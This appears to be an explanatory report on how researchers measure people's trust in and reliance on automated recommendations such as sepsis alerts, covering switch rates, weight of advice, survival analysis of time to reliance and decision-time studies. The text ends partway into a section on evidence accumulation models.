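# Measuring how quickly people come to rely on automated recommendations

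## Trust, reliance and the two intervals that can be timed

An automated recommendation is a suggestion that software makes to a person who keeps the authority to decide, such as a warning that a patient has a dangerous infection or a prompt to rebalance an investment portfolio. Some people act on such suggestions from the first day, some only after months of use, and some never. Researchers in medicine, finance and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have measured parts of this process. People who rely on a system too early follow its mistakes before they have had a chance to notice them, but waiting too long means missing good advice in the meantime.

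Suppose an emergency department has just introduced an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. An alert appears beside a patient's name. A physician opens it, checks the blood pressure and laboratory results, and confirms forty seconds after it appeared that she too suspects sepsis. She doubts the early alerts and re-examines every patient, but from about the thirtieth alert, three weeks in, she starts treatment on most alerts unless something at the bedside contradicts them. The forty seconds are her decision time, which runs from the display of one recommendation to her response. The thirty alerts, or three weeks, are her time to reliance, which is the number of cases, sessions or days from first exposure until the operator (the person who receives the recommendation and decides what to do with it) meets a stated criterion of reliance.

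The time a person takes to respond to each recommendation and the time they take to start relying on the system do not determine each other. One person might spend forty seconds on every alert for years yet accept nearly all of them from her second day. Another might answer each one in five seconds and never come to rely on the system. Something like the second case seems to be common in hospitals. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count from a large academic health system, where pop-ups that clinicians had to act on or acknowledge appeared 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of their time, or just under five seconds each. The same article cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. If the clinicians in the first count behaved at all similarly, most of their responses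 were dismissals.

The longer interval also depends on things that happen when no recommendation is on the screen. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who worked with a machine-learning alert for sepsis at a community hospital. Many of the strongest influences on their trust arose away from judging any particular alert. These included a department head's endorsement, reading how the developers validated the system, and questioning the team that installed it. Timing single decisions would not have captured these influences. The interviews come from one hospital where clinicians had accepted the system unusually well, so they are better evidence that such influences exist than of how much they matter elsewhere.

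### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves the individual vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter. For example, a physician who could check every alert against an instant and infallible blood test would not need to trust the alerts.

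An operator relies on a recommendation when she lets it change or replace her own judgement. If she orders antibiotics for sepsis before the alert appears and then confirms the alert, she agrees with the system without relying on it.

Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The physician believes, from what she has seen, that the alert picks up patients whom others miss. She comes to trust it, intends to act on it, and then does so or fails to. That last step can easily fail, because an operator who trusts a system and means to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021)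 points out that people who distrust a system may still rely on it when they are overworked or badly trained. On one influential account, reliance also depends on self-confidence, because operators hand a task over only when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Trust could then rise for some time with no visible effect.

A clinician may begin to trust an alert long before or long after she begins to act on it, so a study that times the start of one has not timed the start of the other.

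Some researchers place trust later in the sequence. Writing about organisations in 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions with a simple model in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk she perceives, and the result is trust as an intention. If that is right, two operators with the same attitude could begin to rely on a system at different times only because mistakes would have worse consequences for one of them.

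### Compliance and reliance in research on alarms

Researchers who study alarms use the word reliance more narrowly. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means refraining from action when it is silent. A physician complies with a sepsis alert by treating the patients it flags, and relies on it by not searching for sepsis in the patients it doesn't flag. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends these terms because they describe only observable behaviour and don't assume that trust causes it.

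The distinction suggests that false alarms should make people slower to comply, while missed events should make them watch more closely when the alert is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these effects stay separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated voice alert. For one group the alert was always right. For another it caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and for a third it missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

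Students with the false-alarm version went along with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, so they were evidently checking. They also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alert, even on trials where nothing had failed and the alert was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they did not need to. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses appeared to reduce only reliance. With about eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers also told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect, so the experiment shows how people behave once they know a system's weakness, but not how many alarms they would have needed to discover it.

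From here on, this report uses "reliance" broadly, to mean that a recommendation changes or replaces the operator's judgement. This covers both acting on an alarm and leaving things alone because no alarm has sounded. Separate, narrower terms for these two responses fit poorly with portfolio prompts and credit scores, which offer an action or a number and whose absence has no meaning.

The alarm literature does contribute a useful discipline, which is to compare what people do with the system against what they would have done without it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants made decisions unaided and later with a warning system, and the researchers took the shift in their threshold for acting as the measure of compliance and reliance. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* gives a formula in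 the same spirit, taken from work on a clinical reminder system. Write A for taking an action, N for the action being necessary and S for the presence of the warning system. People comply when

P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S),

that is, when they are more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it. If the inequality runs the other way the response is reactance, and the warnings have made people less likely to do what was needed. A physician who treats nine in ten septic patients promptly, with or without an alert, does not comply in this sense, however often her decisions match the alerts.

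### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See use overtrust for trust that exceeds the system's capability and distrust for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones.

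Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-run changes. For example, if a software update made an alert less accurate, an operator would keep trusting it at the old level for a while.

Whether a short time to reliance is good or bad therefore depends on how accurate the system is and what the user knows about it. A physician who routinely accepts alerts from the third one onwards has been hasty if most alerts are false and nobody has told her anything about them. She may have been reasonable if the hospital had already tested the system on thousands of patients like hers and shown her the results.

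### Three families of measure

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it. Kohn and colleagues reviewed the methods in use up to June 2020 and sorted them into self-report, behaviour and physiology.

In self-report, researchers ask participants how much they trust the automation. The most frequently used published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist of trust between people and automation. Because it is long, researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end. Scales that researchers write for their own study, often with a single question, are even more common.

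A questionnaire given once at the end cannot show how quickly trust developed. Suppose three operators each work through fifty cases and then rate their trust at six out of seven. One may have reached that level after three cases, another after forty-five, and the third may have started at seven and dropped. Asking at the start as well would show how much each rating changed, but not when. People also cannot easily work out afterwards when their trust changed. Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians after the alert had been running for at least six months. The clinicians could explain what had built their trust, but their explanations do not show when it developed.

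Frequent short questions track changes in trust better than a single final score. In one method, participants report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer, so researchers can collect dozens of ratings in a block. Kohn and colleagues also describe a proposal to calculate the area under the curve of trust over time and compare it with the system's reliability. This uses far more of the ratings than a final score does, but curves with quite different shapes can have the same area. Repeated questions interrupt the task, and very short scales may be less reliable than long ones.

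Behavioural measures avoid the interruption, because every decision leaves a record. Researchers count how often operators accept recommendations, hand over tasks, take back control or double-check the machine's work, and some treat a short decision time as a sign of trust. Much of this detail is then lost in the analysis. Kohn and colleagues give the example of an operator who complies four times out of five and receives a "trust rate" of 0.8. She would get the same score if she refused the first recommendation and accepted the rest, which looks like growing reliance, or if she accepted four and refused the fifth, which looks like the start of a decline. Workload, perceived risk and other factors besides trust also affect behaviour, so Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to pair behavioural measures with self-report.

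Physiological measures, which include eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity, give the most precise timing but are the hardest to interpret. Eye trackers record on a scale of milliseconds, and researchers generally take frequent glances at the automation as a sign of low trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to behavioural data, but they warn against using skin conductance or heart rate as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

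### Where people start

Two tendencies that researchers have described make it unsafe to assume that reliance climbs slowly from initial distrust. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information, so that people act on wrong recommendations or overlook problems the system has not flagged. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

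An operator with a strong automation bias may rely on a system from the first case. Her time to reliance is close to zero, so the more informative interval is how long she takes to become suitably cautious. An operator averse to automation starts with low reliance and may still be rejecting good advice when the study ends. Both tendencies appear in the interviews by Henry and colleagues. One clinician had seen people quickly default to letting a tool tell them what to do. Others, when asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms were apparent, wanted evidence from clinical trials or the experience of seeing a dismissed alert turn out to be sepsis. Averaging across both kinds of operator can be badly misleading. If half the operators fall from 90% acceptance to 50% while the other half rise from 10% to 50%, the group average stays at 50% throughout, so it shows no sign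 of learning.

Experience does not reliably make people more cautious either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research on complacency, in which operators monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures. Complacency appears to be more likely with highly reliable systems, so a long run of good recommendations can leave an operator less prepared for a bad one.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the time people take to begin relying on automation, or on what to call it. Kohn and colleagues found no universally accepted definition of trust in automation. They list nine kinds of behavioural measure, including decision time and rate of agreement, but none counts the cases an operator sees before she begins to rely on the system. Researchers who want that figure have to choose when to start counting and which behaviour marks the start of reliance. Two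 teams watching the same physician could therefore reasonably disagree, with one reporting that she began to rely on the system after three alerts and the other after thirty.

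## Deciding when reliance has begun

To measure time to reliance, researchers have to choose a starting point, a behaviour that ends the count, and a unit to count in. Depending on these choices, the same series of decisions can give a result of one day or eighteen days.

### Where to start counting

The earliest possible start is the day an organisation installs the system. A count from that day includes weeks when people were on leave or had not heard of the tool, so it depends on the rollout as much as on what people think of the advice. Counting from the end of training removes some of that delay, but it also excludes everyone who never took the training. *A guideline-based preference elicitation tool to enhance shared decision-making* follows the introduction of a tool that helps therapists discuss treatment preferences with patients who have leg pain from narrowed arteries. Of 1,130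 eligible therapists, 728 completed an online course. By the end of the study, 325 of those had used the tool at least once, which is 29% of eligible therapists or 45% of trained ones, and 214 had used it more than once. Trained therapists also had unequal time to try the tool, because 262 of them finished the course only after the first nine months.

In a laboratory the usual start is the first recommendation, which is the same event for every participant. But an operator who already agrees with a recommendation has no opportunity to rely on it. Suppose she agrees with the first six recommendations, then disagrees with the seventh and switches to the machine's answer. Her time to reliance is seven cases if counted from the first recommendation, but she relied at once if counted from the first disagreement. Both counts are defensible, because the six agreements gave her some evidence about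 the aid. The longer count describes how much experience she had with it, and the shorter one describes how readily she accepted its answer over her own.

Some people already rely on recommendations before measurement begins. Meng and Bojinov (2025), in *Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption*, studied how long lawyers at a global firm took to become regular users of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. They measured from 6 October 2024, when the firm's usage records began, to the first week in which a lawyer gave Copilot at least five prompts. Of the 3,874 lawyers, 551 were already regular users at the start. The researchers excluded them because the records did not cover the time when they became regular users. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of change, but it removes many of the quickest adopters. A hospital that starts logging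 responses a year after installing an alert has the same problem.

### Agreement is not reliance

Decisions that match the recommendation are the simplest sign of reliance to look for, but they are weak evidence of it, because two competent judges agree most of the time without consulting each other. Suppose each case has two possible answers, an operator is right on 80% of cases, and an aid is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. When both are wrong they give the same answer, since there is only one wrong answer to give, so they agree on 74% of cases even if the operator never looks at the recommendation.

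The operator's and the aid's errors are rarely independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both. If all the aid's mistakes fell on cases that the operator also got wrong, the two would agree on 90% of cases, again without the aid influencing the operator. If none of their mistakes coincided, they would agree on 70%. An observed agreement rate of 85% could therefore mean that the operator often defers to the aid, or only that both tend to get the same cases wrong.

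Requiring several agreements in a row does not rule out coincidental agreement. An operator who ignores the aid but agrees with it 74% of the time will produce three consecutive agreements after an average of 5.6 cases, and five after about 13.5. A researcher using either rule would record a plausible time to reliance for someone who had not relied on the aid.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows that clinicians can agree with a system at similar rates but be influenced by it to different degrees. In one study, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans before and after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-ray images. Final decisions matched the system in 71% of cases in the first study and 72% in the second. The paper's influence index measures the change in agreement, corrected for chance,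 from before the clinicians saw the advice to after. It was about zero for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided and the system 80%, so if their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 67% of cases without any influence.

Skill at a task can also raise agreement with an automated aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked certified airport screeners and students to find guns and knives in images of luggage. Half of each group had an automated aid. The screeners accepted 76% of its alerts and the students 58%. This difference does not by itself show that the screeners relied on the aid more, because they were better at finding weapons themselves and would have confirmed more of the correct alerts in any case. The aid improved the students'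 detection, but screeners with the aid detected weapons hardly better than screeners without it. The groups had only 15 people each, and the evidence that the aid helped students more than screeners fell just short of statistical significance. The 76% also excludes three screeners who kept the aid switched off throughout.

### Answering before and after the advice

To tell whether a recommendation influenced an operator or merely matched her own judgment, researchers need to know what she would have decided alone. They usually ask her before showing the recommendation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*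 (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this type of procedure. When the advice appears together with the case, researchers have no first answer to compare with the final one, so they cannot tell whether anyone switched.

With both answers in hand, researchers can calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the machine's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in the same way, as the probability

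P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer),

and points out that it has no value when the two answers are the same. The denominator needs checking in every study. If an operator sees 100 recommendations, disagrees with 26 and switches on 13, her switch rate is 50%. Campagner and colleagues also report switches as a share of all recommendations, which would make it 13%.

Studying only disagreements leaves little data. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 disagreements from 27 participants, or fewer than eight per person on average. That is enough to estimate an average but not to trace how each participant changed. In the same analysis, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. An operator may therefore switch late only because she happened to feel confident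 about the cases in her early disagreements.

For numerical answers, the corresponding measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A physician who puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the advice in full, but it can fall outside that range. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes experiments in which people predicted whether speed-daters would want to meet again. In its example, a user starts at 25%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and moves to 75%, which gives a weight of 2. The researchers regarded this as a sign of irrational overtrust. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice. Some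 versions of the formula, including one that Campagner and colleagues list, use absolute differences, so a move away from the advice looks the same as a move towards it.

If the initial estimate equals the advice, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, dropped such cases. Among the rest, the average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The measure is also unstable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 49, sees advice of 50 and ends at 52 has a weight of 3, although she barely moved. A few such cases can dominate an average. A researcher who uses the weight of advice to date the start of reliance must also choose how large a weight counts as reliance.

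The most serious objection to the procedure is that it may change what it measures. Someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it and has examined the case more closely than she might have otherwise. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), earlier experiments found that people decide faster and feel more confident when the recommendation comes first, but anchor on it more. Making them answer first helped reduce their reliance on wrong recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, reports a similar reduction. Some designers of decision aids require a first answer for this reason.

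On a ward, a physician can see a sepsis alert without first writing down her own opinion. An experiment that requires her to write it down first will probably find slower or weaker reliance than the same alert would produce on the ward, at least when the alert is wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a first answer on only a random sample of cases, or by comparing operators who have the aid with similar operators who do not. The comparison does not change anyone's routine, but it measures only the aid's influence on a group, so it cannot identify when a particular person began to rely on it.

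### How much reliance counts, and on which clock

Suppose researchers follow an operator through twelve initial disagreements with the aid and record whether she switched to its answer each time: no, yes, no, no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes. She first switches at the second disagreement, completes a run of three switches at the seventh, and reaches four switches out of the last five at the ninth, a level she keeps until the record ends. If she and the aid disagree on 26% of cases, as in the earlier example, and the disagreements are evenly spaced, these points correspond to the following numbers of cases and days.

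| Criterion | Disagreement | Approximate case | Ward with 10 cases a day | Ward with 2 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First switch | 2nd | 8th | day 1 | day 4 |
| Three switches in a row | 7th | 27th | day 3 | day 14 |
| Four of the last five, sustained | 9th | 35th | day 4 | day 18 |

The first switch is easy to identify, but it may be a whim or a slip. A run of switches is less likely to be an accident, but waiting for one delays the measured start of reliance. An operator who consistently follows the aid in 80% of disagreements from her first day needs, on average, almost five disagreements to complete a run of three. A researcher could wrongly conclude that she learned to rely on the aid during that time. Plotting her reliance curve would help catch the mistake, because the curve would be flat.

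Another option is to wait for a plateau, the level at which the curve stops rising or falling, and to report how long the operator took to get close to it. Some models use a half-life, the time taken to cover half the distance to the plateau. An operator who settles at switching in 30% of disagreements has reached a plateau, even though she will not meet a threshold of 80%. It takes a long record to show that a curve has levelled off rather than paused.

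Whether to measure in cases, days or sessions depends on what the researcher thinks causes the change. If operators learn mainly by seeing whether recommendations turn out to be right, cases are the natural unit, and the two wards in the table should look alike when plotted by case. If endorsements from colleagues matter more, as they did for some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed, days may be better. Sessions suit work that comes in blocks, such as an investor's quarterly review, where a person may forget much of what she learned before the next block begins. Recording the date and number of every case lets a researcher use any of these units later.

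### Operators who have not relied by the end

Some operators leave a study, or reach its end, before they meet the criterion. Their observations are censored, so researchers know only a lower bound on their time to reliance. In an invented example with ten operators, eight first rely on an aid at cases 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. One leaves after case 4 without relying on it, and one has not relied on it by case 20, when the study ends.

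The eight known times average 34/8 = 4.25 cases. This leaves out the two people who had not begun to rely on the recommendations by the end of their observation. The operator who left could have begun at case 5 at the earliest and the other at case 21, so the average for all ten is at least 6. If either would never have relied on the recommendations, the average has no finite value.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the censored operators for as long as they were under observation. At each case where someone begins to rely, the researcher divides the number who begin by the number still waiting, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies the previous share by it. In symbols, with *d* for the number who begin at case *c* and *n* for the number who were still under observation and had not yet begun,

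S(t) = product over all cases c up to t of (1 − d/n),

where S(t) is the estimated share who have not yet relied after case t.

| Case | Still waiting | Begin to rely | Share not yet relying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 × 2/3 = 0.25 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125 |

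The operator who leaves after case 4 counts among those not yet relying on the recommendations at cases 1 to 3, then drops out of the denominator. The share not yet relying falls to 0.5 at case 3, so the median time to reliance is three cases. The final share is 0.125. Excluding her from the data would have given 1/9, or 0.11, and counting her as still not relying at the end would have given 0.2. The last steps of the curve are based on two or three people, so the median is much more dependable than the final values.

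The calculation assumes that people who leave would have behaved like those who stay. If the operator left because she disliked the aid, the estimate overstates how quickly people came to rely on it. Meng and Bojinov make the same assumption about lawyers who disappear from the usage records, which they note can happen when a lawyer leaves the firm or becomes inactive in the system.

Censoring is common in real studies. *Cluster-randomized implementation trial of two facilitation strategies* followed 60 sites of the US Veterans Health Administration as they introduced a new information system, and only 36 fully adopted it. An average over adopters would have ignored 40% of the sites, so the researchers used Kaplan–Meier curves. A study that reports no censoring should also be checked. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) modelled the time until 36 students stopped using the chatbot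 and had no censored observations, but only because each student's history ended on the day they donated it. As the paper acknowledges, a student who kept using the chatbot after that day would appear to have stopped.

Questionnaires create another kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call interval censoring. If an operator reports low trust on Monday and high trust on Friday, the change came at an unknown time between the two reports.

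### The hazard rate

A Kaplan–Meier curve shows how many operators are still holding out. The hazard rate shows how likely they are to give way next. On a clock of cases, it is the probability that an operator begins to rely at a given case if she has not done so before. On a continuous clock, with T for the time at which reliance begins, it is

h(t) = limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + δ | T ≥ t) / δ.

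For the ten operators, the hazard at case 1 is 3/10. Too few operators remained at each later case to estimate its hazard separately, so we can pool those cases. From case 2 onwards, the remaining operators faced 48 cases between them and five began to rely, a hazard of about 0.10 per case. The average of 4.25 doesn't show this high initial rate or the lower, fairly steady rate that followed.

A group's hazard can fall over time even if no individual becomes more reluctant to rely on the recommendations. Suppose that half the operators have a constant 50% chance of starting to rely at each case, and the other half a constant 5% chance. Most of the first half soon start, so those who have not yet started are mostly from the second half, and the group's hazard falls toward 5%.

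Researchers often compare groups by the ratio of their hazards, usually with a Cox model, which estimates the ratio without specifying how the hazard changes over time. Meng and Bojinov examined whether lawyers who had tried the firm's own AI assistant became regular Copilot users sooner. When they counted everyone who ever tried the assistant as a user from the beginning, the hazard ratio was 2.11 for senior lawyers and 2.14 for junior ones. When they counted each lawyer as a user only from the week of first use, the ratios fell to 1.63 and 1.27. The same mistake would be easy to make with clinicians who attend a training course partway through a study, because their weeks before the course should be counted as untrained.

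The unit of time also mattered. Some lawyers first used the assistant and became regular Copilot users in the same week, so weekly records could not show which came first. In the researchers' preferred model, the ratios were about 1.5 for senior lawyers and 1.2 for junior lawyers if they assumed that regular Copilot use came first, and about 1.9 and 1.8 if they assumed that the assistant came first.

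Few researchers appear to have applied these methods to the acceptance of advice, though some have timed related events. Meng and Bojinov timed how long lawyers took to reach five prompts in a week, which a lawyer can do without believing any of the answers. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), the event is a person changing their rating of a robot, and the hazard rises sharply once the robot has finished picking up an item. *Improve the efficiency and accuracy of ophthalmologists’ clinical decision-making* uses survival curves to show how many seconds doctors took to reach a diagnosis, with and without computer support. Raees and Papangelis describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored, and most of the studies in their review use measures tied to each interaction. Many experiments that ask for answers before and after advice probably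 have the data for a survival analysis of switching, provided that the researchers kept a record of the order of the cases.

### Reliance that stops and resumes

A single time to reliance suits an event that happens once, but operators can stop using an aid and return to it. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) describes pathologists who could switch an AI display on and off while they examined images. Of the 29 who used it, 21 had it on for more than half the time, including one who switched it off and on early in the session before leaving it on. The other eight kept it off for more than three-quarters of the time but turned it on briefly for each image. These eight look much like the rest if reliance begins at first use, but they never begin to rely on the display if the criterion is having it on most of the time.

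Errors can interrupt reliance too. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found in experiments that an error soon after people started using an algorithm caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, whereas a later error had a smaller, temporary effect. An operator who stops relying on recommendations after a late error may therefore resume within a few cases, and a study that ends before she does would misclassify her.

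One remedy is to record each spell of reliance separately. If an operator relies on an aid from case 6 to case 14, ignores it from case 15 to case 21 and then relies on it again, she has a time to first reliance of six cases, a first spell of nine cases and a gap of seven. Researchers can apply survival methods to each interval and treat any still running when the study ends as censored. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) applies these methods to the time until a person next uses a digital assistant, and treats those who do not return during the study as censored. Spells from one operator resemble each other more than spells from different operators, so an analysis that treats them all as independent will overstate its precision.

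The other remedy is to include persistence in the definition. *Developing and validating predictive models of electronic health record tool adoption* counts any use within 12 months of a tool's release as adoption, and at least one use in the last four of those months as sustained use. This excludes people who tried the tool once and forgot it, but two uses many months apart would qualify. Stricter rules need longer studies. If reliance must last for ten cases, an operator who begins relying on the recommendations at case 15 of 20 cannot meet the criterion.

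### Reporting a time to reliance

To reproduce a measurement of time to reliance, another researcher needs to know what event started the count, how much experience the operators already had, and how the researchers handled operators who relied on the recommendations from the outset. The report should say how the researchers established each operator's own judgement, and whether operators had to record it before seeing the recommendation. It should also give the exact criterion for reliance, including whether they dated reliance from the first or last case in a run, and how they treated lapses. Times given in days or sessions are hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of cases in each and how often the operator's own judgement differed from the recommendation.

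The quality and order of the advice matter as well. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) made the first two recommendations correct because earlier work had found that wrong ones at the start could bias people against the system. Two studies with equally accurate aids could find quite different times to reliance if only one took this precaution. Readers also need to know whether operators learned the outcomes. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found no change in reliance over successive tasks, which its researchers expected because participants received no feedback.

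Finally, the report should give the length of follow-up, the number of operators at each stage who were still being followed and had not yet relied on the aid, and the number censored, with reasons. For the ten invented operators, the result might read: "Ten operators new to the aid were followed for up to 20 cases from the first recommendation. Eight relied on it at least once, and the median time to first reliance was 3 cases (Kaplan–Meier). One left after case 4 without relying on it, and one had not relied on it by case 20."

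## Time taken to decide on a single recommendation

Decision time is much easier to record than time to reliance, because software can log when a recommendation appears and when the operator responds. It is weak evidence of trust unless the researcher also knows how long similar decisions take without the advice, because people answer quickly or slowly for many reasons other than trust. Researchers still often interpret accepting advice in two seconds as trust and taking twenty seconds as doubt.

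### Recording decision time

Decision times are hard to compare between studies that show advice at different stages of a case. Suppose a physician opens a patient's record, a sepsis alert appears 20 seconds later, and she confirms it 40 seconds after that. Her decision time is 40 seconds, although she had already been thinking about the patient for 20. If the alert had appeared with the record, the same minute of work would have given a decision time of 60 seconds.

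Researchers also have to decide which responses to count. Very short times usually come from slips, and very long ones may mean that the operator was called away. If a physician answers four alerts in 5 seconds each and takes ten minutes to answer a fifth because she was interrupted, her mean decision time is 124 seconds and her median is 5 seconds.

Excluding incorrect decisions changes what the average decision time measures. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose between two plans with automated advice, and the researchers calculated decision times from correct decisions only. Researchers commonly do this to keep errors from distorting the average. But following wrong advice produces an incorrect decision, so the average leaves out every case of over-reliance. A researcher who wants to know whether people accept wrong advice hastily needs the times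 of those decisions too.

### Other reasons for a fast response

A fast decision is ambiguous evidence of reliance. A physician who confirms a sepsis alert in three seconds may trust it, but she may also have diagnosed sepsis before the alert appeared, or the patient may be so obviously septic that anyone would have agreed at once. She may be rushing because her waiting room is full, she may know exactly where to look after using the screen hundreds of times, or she may not have read the alert at all. The same ambiguity applies to an insurance reviewer who approves a claim within seconds.

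Slow responses are ambiguous too. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to pick out a hostile ship and could gather information step by step before choosing. Those who took more steps tended to be more accurate, with or without an automated aid, so some of the slower participants may simply have been more thorough.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, used a design that separates several of these causes. Twenty-four participants watched pairs of simulated aircraft approach a crossing point and judged whether they would pass too close to each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers matched the aided pairs with unaided pairs that had the same speeds and distances, but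 changed the call signs and the angle of approach so that participants would not recognise them. On unaided trials, a row of hash signs replaced the advice.

| | With advice | Matched cases without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right: correct decisions | 94% | 89% |
| Advice right: time for correct decisions | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong: correct decisions | 73% | 89% |
| Advice wrong: time for correct decisions | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

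Correct advice made participants more accurate but no faster. When the advice was wrong, participants who rejected it took almost half a second longer than they did on matching cases without advice. This slowdown is easy to miss when all the aided trials are combined. Only one recommendation in ten was wrong, so the combined average for correct decisions would be about 2.1 seconds, hardly different from the unaided average.

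The unaided trials also show how much participants sped up through practice alone. Their average time for correct decisions fell from 2.22 seconds in the first session to 1.82 in the second, compared with a fall from 2.61 to 1.95 with advice. Most of the improvement therefore also appeared without the aid, and a researcher who had only the aided trials could have mistaken it for growing trust. A further analysis suggested that the advice had less influence on decisions in the second session, even though participants were deciding faster.

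Matched cases control for difficulty, and running both conditions in each session, in a balanced order, controls for practice. Wrong recommendations help detect inattention, because an operator who accepts everything without looking will get those cases wrong. The participants got 73% of them right, so they were clearly looking at the aircraft. The design does not show whether participants had already decided when they took in the advice. To find out, researchers would need to ask participants for a first answer on some cases and compare their response times when the advice agreed with that answer and when it did not.

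Even a well-matched design can only show how advice changes decision times on average, so it cannot explain why a particular physician confirmed an alert in three seconds.

The scoring probably encouraged participants to check the advice. It penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. Participants did not know the exact weights, but the researchers told them that accepting wrong advice carried a much larger penalty. An aid might save people time if the penalties for mistakes were small. Still, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reported a similar result with a different task, sorting shapes into categories. Valid automated cues did not change the efficiency of participants' decisions, although the cues helped with difficult shapes.

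In the hostile-ship experiment, participants took an average of 15.9 steps before deciding with the aid and 20.0 without it, and they were also more accurate with it. The aid probably saved steps because participants had to search for their information and it could spare them some of the search, whereas in the aircraft task everything was on the screen from the start. A sepsis alert might save a physician time if it led her straight to an abnormal blood test, but not if she would have read the same results anyway.

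### Evidence accumulation models

Raw decision times cannot show why right advice saved no time or why wrong advice slowed people so much. Strickland and colleagues investigated this with an evidence accumulation model, which treats a decision as a race between the possible answers.

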